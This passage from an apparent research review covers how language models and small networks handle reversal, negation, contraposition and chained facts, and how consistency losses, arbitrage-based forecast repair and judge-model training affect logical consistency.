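The number of examples cannot explain the whole pattern, though it could explain the failures with 30 facts or 140 pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed with 50,000 people, while some of Kim and colleagues' networks succeeded with 500 families. The successes of Zhu and colleagues' models don't conflict with the earlier failures, because the fact was in the prompt when the models succeeded in context, and the names stayed in the same order when they succeeded with stored facts.

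Kim and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the failures. Allen-Zhu and Li used weight decay of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.01 in fine-tuning, well below the range where Kim and colleagues saw any success. Kim and colleagues' question was also easier. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, so the prompt "Dalton Scott Wall father" already gives most of the answer. The network only has to choose a first name from ten relatives, of whom three are fathers. Guessing among those three would score 33 percent, and the failing network that Kim and colleagues examined scored below 40 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li's prompts gave no such clue to the name.

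The layout of the text differs too. Berglund and colleagues put the two orders of a celebrity fact in separate documents, while Kim and colleagues put each family in a single document and shuffled its sentences 1,000 times. In the shuffled documents, a child's name often appears before the father's, so the network is trained to produce the father's name after the child's. Allen-Zhu and Li also shuffled some of their biographies, but the person's name still came first, so the model could copy it at any later mention.

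Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Training on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies with weight decay above 1.0 would test whether too little regularization caused the failure to generalize. Giving the relatives in Kim and colleagues' data unrelated surnames would show how much their networks relied on the shared family name.

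## Negation, contraposition and chained facts

Models have trouble with negation, contraposition and chains of facts as well as with reversal. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that train a model on statements in some forms and test it on others. The rest comes from testing models after training, which shows how consistent they are but not how they became so.

### Applying "not" to an operator for the first time

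In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small networks to output truth values that make a logical formula true. For "not a, and (b or c)", a network could answer that a is false and b is true, but any other values that made the formula true also counted as correct. The formulas had up to five variables and used five operators: "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" (exactly one of the two is true) and "if and only if" (both are true or neither is).

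After training on 800,000 formulas of all kinds, a transformer with about 1.8 million parameters solved 94 percent of new ones. Langedijk and colleagues then made seven new training sets, each missing one pattern. In one set, "not" never applied directly to an "or". Where possible, they replaced the excluded pattern with an equivalent one instead of deleting the formula. For example, "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", so replacing one with the other keeps the formula's solutions the same. A network trained on this set had seen "or" many times and "not" applied to variables and other operators, so it only had to combine the two to handle "not" applied to an "or".

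The transformers lost little or no accuracy on four of the seven missing patterns. They could apply "not" to a variable they had never seen negated, and they could combine "and" with "exclusive or" for the first time. But they failed when the missing pattern was "not" applied to "and", "or" or "exclusive or". For example, a plain transformer solved "not (e and b)" by making e and b both true, which is the solution to "e and b". To see how common this was, Langedijk and colleagues removed the "not" from the test formulas and checked whether the answers changed. Plain transformers ignored the "not" more often than the other networks.

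Those other networks had more structure built in. One was a transformer that received each symbol's place in the formula's tree, one linked each operator directly to the parts it applies to, and one read the formula symbol by symbol. The added structure improved accuracy when "not" was combined with "and" or "exclusive or", but accuracy stayed well below that on the four easier patterns. None of the networks could solve even "not (a or b)" without training on that pattern. The one that read symbol by symbol answered "not (e or c)" by making e false and leaving c open, which would have solved "not (e and c)", a pattern it had seen in training.

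Part of this difference may come from how easy the formulas are to guess. Of the four ways to assign truth values to a and b, three satisfy "not (a and b)", two satisfy "not (a exclusive-or b)" and only one satisfies "not (a or b)". A network that learned only that "not" should change the answer would do best on "not (a and b)". So the improvement in two of three cases may overstate how much the added structure helped the networks learn negation.

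This experiment measured instance transfer if a negated "or" is a new instance of negation, and rule transfer if it is a new kind of constraint. For the plain transformers it was in effect a new kind, since Langedijk and colleagues conclude that these models must learn negation separately for each operator. However, the networks were tiny, and large language models are trained on far more varied uses of "not".

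An older experiment found a similar weakness with new words instead of new combinations. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, trained four networks, none of them transformers, to identify the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "all pigs sleep" and "some pigs don't sleep" negate each other, because exactly one of them is true. The test sentences contained nouns and verbs that the networks had never seen, as in "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug". These also negate each other, whatever "blicket" and "wug" mean.

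With familiar words, the networks classified 93 to 96 percent of new pairs correctly. With invented words, Goodwin and colleagues swapped the two sentences in each pair that a network had classified correctly. If X negates Y then Y negates X, so the answer should stay the same. The networks correctly classified only 57 to 67 percent of the swapped negation pairs after training on about 52,000 pairs, and 66 to 84 percent after training on about 479,000. For the other six relations, they scored between 87 and 100 percent.

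The networks may also have had less practice with negation than with other relations. Goodwin and colleagues made each noun and verb appear equally often, so they could not also balance the relations. But rarity alone doesn't explain why the score depended so heavily on which invented words were used. The standard deviation between sets of words with the same structure was 24 to 38 percentage points.

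### Contraposition after training

Evidence on training and contraposition is scarcer and older. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *RobustLR*, fine-tuned language models on short lists of facts and rules, then replaced the rules with their contrapositives. For example, "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" became the equivalent "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". The models almost perfectly solved new problems of the kind they had trained on, but they were not reliably consistent when a rule appeared in an equivalent form. They had the most trouble with negation, which is always introduced when a positive rule is replaced with its contrapositive.

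*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) offers a small piece of evidence that transfer is possible. The study trained a small and a large model on the same few patterns of argument. The large model then seemed to recognize an argument whose pattern was missing from its training. The argument uses contraposition to conclude that Hermes is not a philosopher because he lacks something that all philosophers have. The small model did not recognize it. Success on a new pattern would be rule transfer, but one example is not enough to establish it.

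### Chaining facts that the model learned separately

The theory of weight asymmetry predicts that a model trained on "A → B" and "B → C" will have trouble going directly from A to C. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had only partial success on syllogisms, which are a similar case.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what a model needs to chain facts in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. In a typical chain, the model has to work out when Barack's wife was born from the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It has to do this in its weights, without writing down the name "Michelle".

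An ordinary transformer may identify Michelle in its early layers, but the later layers, which must then supply her birth year, have not learned to look up facts from this internal representation of her. He and colleagues therefore used a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can look up the second fact with the same weights as the first.

Their data contained 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model trained on all of these facts and on about 684,000 chained questions built from 38,000 of them. The other 2,000 facts never appeared in a chain during training, and each test question joined two of them. This measures instance transfer, because the model had seen other facts both alone and in chains.

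The model fit its training data after about 100,000 steps but could not yet answer the test questions. After another 200,000 steps, He and colleagues could regularly decode the correct middle entity from the model's internal states. The model reliably used that entity to reach the answer only after a million steps. Researchers call it *grokking* when a model improves like this long after mastering its training data.

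More examples could replace most of the extra training. He and colleagues added chains that joined each of the 2,000 facts to an ordinary fact, sometimes as the first step and sometimes as the second. The model then learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 training steps, using the same internal method. When they added only the chains with one of the 2,000 facts as the second step, the model also learned to answer the test questions, but without first identifying the middle entity. High accuracy on untrained chains therefore did not show which method the model had learned.

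The difference became clear when He and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts. The training data also included 8,000 old facts and the chains built from them, but no chains with the new facts. The model that had learned to find the middle entity could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain. When the new fact was the second step, the model usually identified the right middle entity but then failed to give the answer. In the example, a model that had just learned who Barack's wife was could say when she was born, but a model that had just learned Michelle's birth year could not say when Barack's wife was born. The model that had learned the other method could not combine new and old facts at all.

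A likely reason is that training on "Michelle was born in 1964" teaches the model to recall 1964 when the prompt contains Michelle's name. In a chain, it must recall the year from its own internal representation of Michelle. This resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model represents the same person differently as a subject and as an answer. To use new facts in the second step, the model needed either another long period of training or many more chains containing those facts.

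These results may not extend to ordinary language models, since He and colleagues studied only transformers that reuse their layers. They believe that standard transformers cannot learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, however extensively they are trained. Even in transformers that reuse their layers, learning to chain one set of facts did not enable the model to chain all the facts it learned later.

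### Equivalent questions for finished models

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and the fact that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer changes from yes to no.

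A model is consistent on a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. Each of the last three columns of the table gives the percentage of families in which the model answered both the base question and that column's reformulation correctly.

| Model | Base question | All five | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% |
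| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% |

Some gap is expected, because getting five questions right is harder than getting one right. A model that answered each question correctly 98.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in 94.6 percent of families, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 60.3 percent. Rewording in general doesn't explain the difficulty either, since the model scored 98.7 percent on a control that only put the question in the passive voice. The contrapositive column is a rough measure, however. In a family about cats, the question labeled contrapositive asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is not a contrapositive.

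Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but left GPT-5.4 consistent on 86.6 percent of families overall. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 50 to 94 percent on families with nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 percent on families about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. Some of these answers might be defensible, depending on the questions, because in modern logic "all the club's members are lawyers" does not imply that some member is a lawyer; the club might have no members. Excluding this category, GPT-5.4 with reasoning was consistent on 97.7 percent of families.

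This kind of test cannot show how a model became consistent. o4-mini may have trained on many contrapositives and double negations, learned a rule from other material, or worked out each answer from scratch. All three explanations fit the same score, but they would lead to different results on a kind of constraint that was missing from training. A low score could also come from either a lack of examples or a failure to generalize from many. Most of the questions state their premises, so the results are weak evidence about facts stored in the model's weights. The gains from reasoning also depend on extra computation for each answer.

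Gu and Chen ran their tests in April 2026, but newer models still have trouble with simple negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a "not", so that any other city would be a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent. Repeated answers were also common on logic puzzles and questions about pictures, so the problem is probably not just that models treat an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error.

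### How a model processes "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside six smaller open models to find out why negation fails. They gave the models pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". The models preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one 92 to 97 percent of the time on prompts without negation, but only 45 to 58 percent of the time on negated prompts. Adding "not" moved their preference in the right direction on at least 95 percent of pairs, but often too weakly to change the answer.

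Zhou and colleagues trace many of these failures to attention in the later layers, which favors words that often occur with the negated concept. A model may complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When they disabled this attention from a certain layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

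They also found two mechanisms that produce correct answers. In *suppression*, the model lowers the scores of words related to the negated concept. In *construction*, it builds a representation of the whole negated phrase and raises the scores of words that fit it, such as "solid" for "not gas". Early layers carry information about "not" to the position of the word "gas". Attention in the middle layers then moves the combined result to the end of the prompt, and later layers raise the scores of particular answers.

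To estimate how common each mechanism is, Zhou and colleagues examined the ten words that each of several middle layers promoted or suppressed most. They used a language model to check whether any of these words were related to the concept. They found evidence of construction in more than 80 percent of examples and of suppression in more than 30 percent, and concluded that construction plays the larger role. But many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so matches for construction may be easier to find.

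*How Language Models Compute Negation*, which examines Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also finds that "not" first combines with information about the relation, rather than flipping the answer at the end. Yoon and colleagues agree that "not" has its effect through other words in the prompt, but they give suppression a larger role. In the models they studied, "not" weakens recall of the original answer, strengthens the general category and promotes a member of that category that the model tends to name. The model might answer "Paris" to the negated question about Spain because it tends to name Paris, without using the fact that Madrid is the capital to rule out Madrid.

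The difference may come from the questions. "Not a gas" leaves a few familiar alternatives that a model can represent, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with nothing else in common.

Models repeated answers more often when they were more confident in them. The negation constraint on probabilities requires the opposite, because a system that is more confident in X should be less inclined to accept "not X". Yoon and colleagues' account explains this pattern, since the suppression was often too weak to overcome a strong original preference. In one part of Gemma 3, attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it failed.

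Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 to make a larger correction when its original answer was more confident. They calculated a target score for each possible answer:

target = original score + β × (score with "not" − original score)

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris scores 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, which leaves Madrid ahead. Doubling these changes (β = 2) gives target scores of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. The method chooses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead by a required margin, which grows with the original gap between the top two answers.

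The training questions all came from one general-knowledge set. On five other sets, including the logic puzzles and the questions about pictures, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9 to 85.0 percent, and almost all the new answers belonged to the right category. This is strong evidence of instance transfer across topics, but the questions were all of the same kind, so it does not show that practice with "not" helps with contraposition or probabilities.

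Ordinary fine-tuning on chosen replacement answers reached a similar 86.5 percent, but largely by teaching the model to repeat a few stock answers. When the excluded answer was the model's usual replacement, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 percent. The confidence-based method raised it to 40.2 percent, so the model still repeated the excluded answer in most of these cases.

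### How negation differs from reversal

Reversing a fact changes the order of the entities but keeps the statement true, whereas negating it keeps the order and adds an operator that changes whether the statement is true. The reversal curse is mainly a failure of recall, and it largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Trouble with negation can remain even when the input contains everything the model needs, as it did for the networks that solved formulas and for GPT-5.4-mini when it was given the rule about rain.

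Remedies for the reversal curse may therefore not help with negation. Masked training lets a model use text on both sides of a gap, but access to both sides was not enough in the experiments on negation. Three of Goodwin and colleagues' four networks read each sentence in both directions, and Langedijk and colleagues' transformers could see the whole formula before answering.

Reversal and negation also require opposite effects from a training step. Learning "A is B" should make the reversed statement more likely, while learning X should make "not X" less likely, so the gradients of the losses on X and "not X" should point in opposing directions. But a sentence and its negation share almost all their words, so a step that makes a completion more likely after one may also make it more likely after the other, as in Richardson and colleagues' example about drinking and driving. A training method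 that made a model treat similar statements alike could therefore improve its reversals but worsen its negations.

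## Training and optimizing against consistency checks

A developer can also train a model directly for consistency. A consistency loss penalizes the model when its answers to two or more questions violate a constraint. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so the developer can use unlabeled questions.

### Turning a logical rule into a loss

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, did this for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Contradiction is symmetric, so if P contradicts H, H contradicts P. Other rules relate three sentences. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must also contradict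 the last.

A model can be accurate and still break consistency rules. One version of BERT scored about 90 percent on a standard test. But when its answers on two pairs of sentences implied that a third pair was contradictory, it failed to predict that contradiction about 46 percent of the time.

A logical rule is either satisfied or broken, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues replace "A and B" with the product ab of the two probabilities. They replace "if A then B" with min(1, b/a), which is 1 when B is at least as probable as A and falls as B becomes less probable. The negative logarithm of the result is the loss. Symmetry requires the implication to hold in both directions, so for one pair of sentences

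L(symmetry) = |log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

where c is the probability of contradiction. If the model gives 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the two probabilities are equal, it is zero.

Transitivity works the same way. If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z. With e for the probability of entailment, the loss for this rule is

max(0, log e(P, H) + log e(H, Z) − log e(P, Z))

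If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the first two entailments, the loss is zero as long as the third has a probability of at least 0.81. If the third has a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.48. The full transitivity loss adds three similar terms for other combinations of labels. For a labeled example, the same method produces the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Li and colleagues therefore add all the losses, with a weight on each consistency term.

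The conversion from logic to probability is not exact. If the model gives 0.5 to each of the first two entailments, the loss requires at least 0.25 for the third. But the first two could each have probability 0.5 and never be true together, so a coherent system could give the third a probability of 0. The correct lower bound for a conjunction is P(X) + P(Y) − 1. Li and colleagues mention a conversion that uses this bound, but it can produce zero gradients, which would stop the model from learning.

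### Results on new sentences

Li and colleagues took a BERT model they had already fine-tuned on labeled pairs and fine-tuned it again on the labels together with the consistency losses. They applied these losses to unlabeled data: the labeled pairs with their sentences swapped, 100,000 pairs of image captions and 100,000 triples of captions. They then tested the model on new captions. The table gives the percentage of test cases with a violation, averaged over three runs.

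| Training | Symmetry violations | Transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3% | 4.5% |
| Plus symmetry loss on swapped pairs | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Plus symmetry loss on caption pairs | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Plus transitivity loss on caption triples | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Accuracy on the labeled test sets changed by no more than 0.3 points.

The fall in symmetry violations is instance transfer. The two middle rows also test rule transfer, because those models were trained on symmetry but not on transitivity. Their transitivity violations fell from 4.5 percent to as little as 1.3 percent, which looks like a clear success.

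However, the model may have become more consistent simply by answering "neutral" more often. A model that always answers "neutral" never predicts a contradiction for a pair in one order but not the other, and it never triggers any of the four transitivity rules. Li and colleagues warn that without labeled examples, their losses can push every prediction toward "neutral". The labels prevented this, but the share of test pairs that the model called neutral still rose from 60 to 84 percent after training with all the losses.

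Much of the improvement in symmetry was nevertheless real. In one run, the original model predicted contradiction in both orders for 10,712 pairs and in only one order for 16,091. After training, these numbers fell to 4,025 and 1,302. So when the model predicted contradiction in at least one order, it did so in both 76 percent of the time, up from 40 percent.

The results for transitivity are weaker. Violations of the rule in the Berlin example fell from 1.8 to 0.2 percent of all triples, mainly because the model predicted entailment and contradiction less often, so the rule applied to only about 400 triples, down from 3,600. Where the rule did apply, the model still broke it 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.6 percent before. The rule that entailment carries over from one step to the next shows the same pattern, with violations falling from 16.0 to 15.1 percent of the triples where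 it applied. Compliance with the other two rules improved more, but they only forbid a certain label, so the model can satisfy them by answering "neutral".

These figures come from a model trained directly on transitivity. Li and colleagues give no such breakdown for the models trained only on symmetry, so their apparent rule transfer may also come from the shift toward "neutral". That shift may have been correct, since two random captions on the same topic often neither entail nor contradict each other. But nobody labeled the captions, so we can't tell how many of the new answers were right.

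The benefit to transitivity also depended on the data. When Li and colleagues used only the swapped pairs, transitivity violations rose from 2.1 percent with a hundredth of the labeled data to 3.0 percent with all of it. They suggest that the captions' vocabulary differed too much from that of the labeled sentences, and that training on one kind of consistency might not always help with another.

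### Losses that reward certainty

Later work often uses a different penalty, the semantic loss. It treats the model's answers as independent yes-or-no events and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that they satisfy the constraint. Richardson and colleagues use this loss to connect the evaluation of models with their training. If a model gives probability p to X and q to "not X", the constraint is that exactly one of them is true, and the loss is

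−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

A few values show what this loss favors.

| P(X) | P(not X) | Sum | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The incoherent pair, 0.9 and 0.3, has a lower loss than the coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is zero only when the model is certain that one answer is true and the other is false. This may be acceptable for settled facts, such as whether a robin is a bird, but in a forecaster it would penalize justified uncertainty. A system like the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would need a loss that is zero for every coherent pair, such as (p + q − 1)².

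*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a question-answering model on implications with the semantic loss improved both accuracy and consistency on test facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the premises worked less well. About 90 percent of the facts were false, and the model tended to label any statement "false". The test involved the same kind of constraint as the training, so this was instance transfer. The researchers expect such transfer only where the training and test facts cover similar subject matter.

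Training with such a loss also requires correctly written constraints. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), researchers used logical formulas written by language models as penalties in training. One formula, written by an 8-billion-parameter model, lowered the trained system's consistency score by 0.23. Overly permissive formulas did much less harm, and two still raised consistency slightly.

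### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency in forecasts by treating a forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating how much profit a trader could guarantee. This measure doesn't favor forecasts that are more certain.

In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p receives log(p/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, and it is zero when the prices are coherent.

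For the negation constraint, let f be the forecast for X and g the forecast for "not X". The trader moves these prices to a coherent pair, p and 1 − p. The total profit is

- log(p/f) + log(p/(1 − g)) if X is true
- log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) + log((1 − p)/g) if X is false

Raising p increases one of these and lowers the other, so the best guarantee comes from the p that makes them equal. Solving for it gives

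V = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for "not X". The two square roots, √0.2 = 0.4472 and √0.3 = 0.5477, add up to 0.9949, so V is about 0.01. To collect this profit, the trader moves the prices to 0.449 and 0.551. If X is true, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first price and gains 0.1166 on the second. If X is false, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The net profit is about 0.01 either way.

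Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. The same error produces a larger V when forecasts are near 0 or 1. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but their V is about 0.057. The measure expresses every violation as a profit, so violations of different constraints can be added together.

Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended on the constraint. For the rule that P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y), the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Some of the correlation may reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so it doesn't show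 that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

### Repairing forecasts after the model has answered

Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's outputs when someone asks a question, without training the model's weights. It generates logically related questions, gets the model's forecasts for all of them, and works out the coherent prices that the trader would choose. It then returns the new price for the original question. In the example above, it would replace 0.5 with 0.449.

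The program's forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because it generates new related questions each time. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program would return about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which are as far apart as before. Applying the procedure to its own outputs can reduce such gaps, but when the check is negation, each additional round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds require 16 forecasts per answer.

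With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the program became more consistent on the checks it was using. Consistency improved most for negation, less for paraphrases and least for the law of total probability. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement on checks the program was not using, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They call these runs preliminary because high costs limited them to a few of their ten checks.

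A small example shows why repairing one constraint need not help with another. Suppose the model gives these forecasts:

| Question | Before | After repairing negation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.449 |
| Not X | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| X and Y | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Not (X and Y) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

At first, the forecast for "X and Y" is lower than the forecast for X, as the conjunction constraint requires. The program leaves the last two forecasts unchanged because they already sum to 1. But its repair lowers the forecast for X below the forecast for "X and Y", which violates the constraint.

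This experiment does not test whether a trained network transfers what it learns from one rule to others, because the model learned nothing. Training on negation might change the information that the model uses for all four questions, in which case the forecast for "X and Y" would also move. Or the model might only learn to imitate the program's local corrections. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on ArbitrageForecaster's outputs, which could show which happens, but they leave this to future work.

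### Training for the same answer to every phrasing

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, did train the weights, but on the simpler constraint that a model should give the same answer however a question is worded. Their method, Chain of Guidance, produces the training data. GPT-4 paraphrases each question in four ways, answers the paraphrases and shortens its answers. For each phrasing, it then picks the best answer from a list that also contains the original correct answer. Raj and colleagues used the resulting questions and answers to train two smaller models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

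They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank tuning, which keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536 numbers.

The main test used held-out questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about facts and common misconceptions. The score measures how closely a model's answers to different phrasings of the same question agree. Llama 3 scored 0.216 before training and reached the following scores afterwards.

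| Training data | Low-rank tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without Chain of Guidance | 0.236 | 0.501 |
| With Chain of Guidance | 0.270 | 0.531 |

Raj and colleagues then took models trained only on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets of questions. After low-rank tuning, Llama 2 was slightly less consistent than before and Llama 3 slightly more. After full fine-tuning, the models were much more consistent. This is evidence of instance transfer to questions quite unlike those in the training data. The tests covered only paraphrases, so they did not measure rule transfer.

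Full fine-tuning's advantage may have less to do with consistency than it seems. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3's score from 0.216 to 0.501 even without Chain of Guidance, which added only another 0.03. Training on any set of similar answers may make a model's style more uniform, and uniform answers agree more often. To check whether consistency came with more correct answers, Raj and colleagues had people grade the answers of the low-rank version of Llama 2. The share of pairs with two correct answers rose only from 32.6 to 34.7 percent. They did not report this check for full fine-tuning, which raised the score most.

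The comparison may also be unfair to low-rank tuning, because Raj and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, and low-rank tuning usually works better with a higher one. Full fine-tuning made the models worse at school mathematics. Raj and colleagues called the result of full fine-tuning on a larger mix of questions with Chain of Guidance "unusable in a number of other tasks".

### Training a judge on a set of rules

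A more recent experiment used a constraint that links many answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether an AI system's reply breaks any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification for its models. A model can judge all the rules together or one at a time. If it finds that a reply breaks any single rule, it should also find a violation when it judges the rules together.

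All six models they tested often failed to do this. They were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Most of the inconsistency came from models being more lenient when they saw the full set. For example, one reply told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all the rules.

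When Liao and colleagues made the models judge every rule before giving an overall verdict in the same response, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones. The models could apply the constraint to verdicts they had already given in that response, much as models can reverse a fact in the prompt, but they still contradicted themselves across separate requests.

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Before training, they recorded the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. During training, the model judged the full set of rules and received a higher reward the more likely its verdict was to match the one implied by the separate verdicts. A penalty for drifting away from the original model made it hard to earn the reward by changing its verdicts on individual rules.

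On held-out scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. Training changed 36.4 percent of the model's verdicts on the full set but only 3.7 percent of its verdicts on individual rules, as Liao and colleagues intended. This is instance transfer, because the scenarios were new but the constraint was the same. The model's reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens per verdict on the full set, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

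The result also does not show that the verdicts became more correct. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare them with, and they note that training the individual verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid. Training the overall verdict to match the individual ones, as they did, could make a judge too strict. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation 2 percent of the time when it judges a single rule, and that these errors are independent. Over 57 rules, it will report at least one violation in about 68 percent of harmless cases (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). A model trained to match those separate verdicts would become more consistent by condemning more harmless replies.

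### Useless ways to satisfy a constraint

If the separate verdicts usually include at least one violation, a judge that answers "yes" to every question about the full set can score well on consistency while being useless. The inconsistency rate alone cannot rule this out. Liao and colleagues counted Gemma's verdicts to check for it and found that the model still answered "yes", "no" and "unsure".

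Implications have a similar loophole. "If X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a model can satisfy it by rejecting every X. Even random yes-or-no answers satisfy an implication 75 percent of the time, because only one of the four combinations breaks it. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far a model has moved from chance toward a perfect score:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

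A model that satisfies an implication with probability 0.8 has a corrected score of (0.8 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.2. For a chain of two steps, where random answers succeed 87.5 percent of the time, an uncorrected score of 0.8 is worse than chance.

Tests by Richardson and colleagues show that a simple constraint can be misleading. One implication they tested was that if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, satisfied such implications better than chance in about 80 percent of cases, compared with only 45 percent for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smallest model usually gave the broader word, such as "mammal", a higher probability than the narrower one, while the largest usually did the reverse. A model that favored broad words would pass even if it had learned nothing about golden retrievers. Richardson and colleagues caution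 against concluding that the larger models reason less well.

As a safeguard, Li and colleagues keep labeled examples in the training data, which penalizes a model for answering "neutral" every time. But labels protect only the kinds of question they cover, and a developer may want consistency training most where labels are scarce. Paleka and colleagues suggest randomly selecting checks for each training question, or having a second system search for checks that the model will fail. They expect that it would be difficult to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world.

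How much variety is enough depends on which checks the sample includes. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten kinds of check that Paleka and colleagues use, including negation, paraphrase, conjunction and the law of total probability. It fails the other three. One of these requires that P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y), but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A model trained only on the first seven could therefore answer 0.5 to every question without any consistency penalty, while including any one of the other three would penalize it.

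## What these results predict for coherence learned from samples

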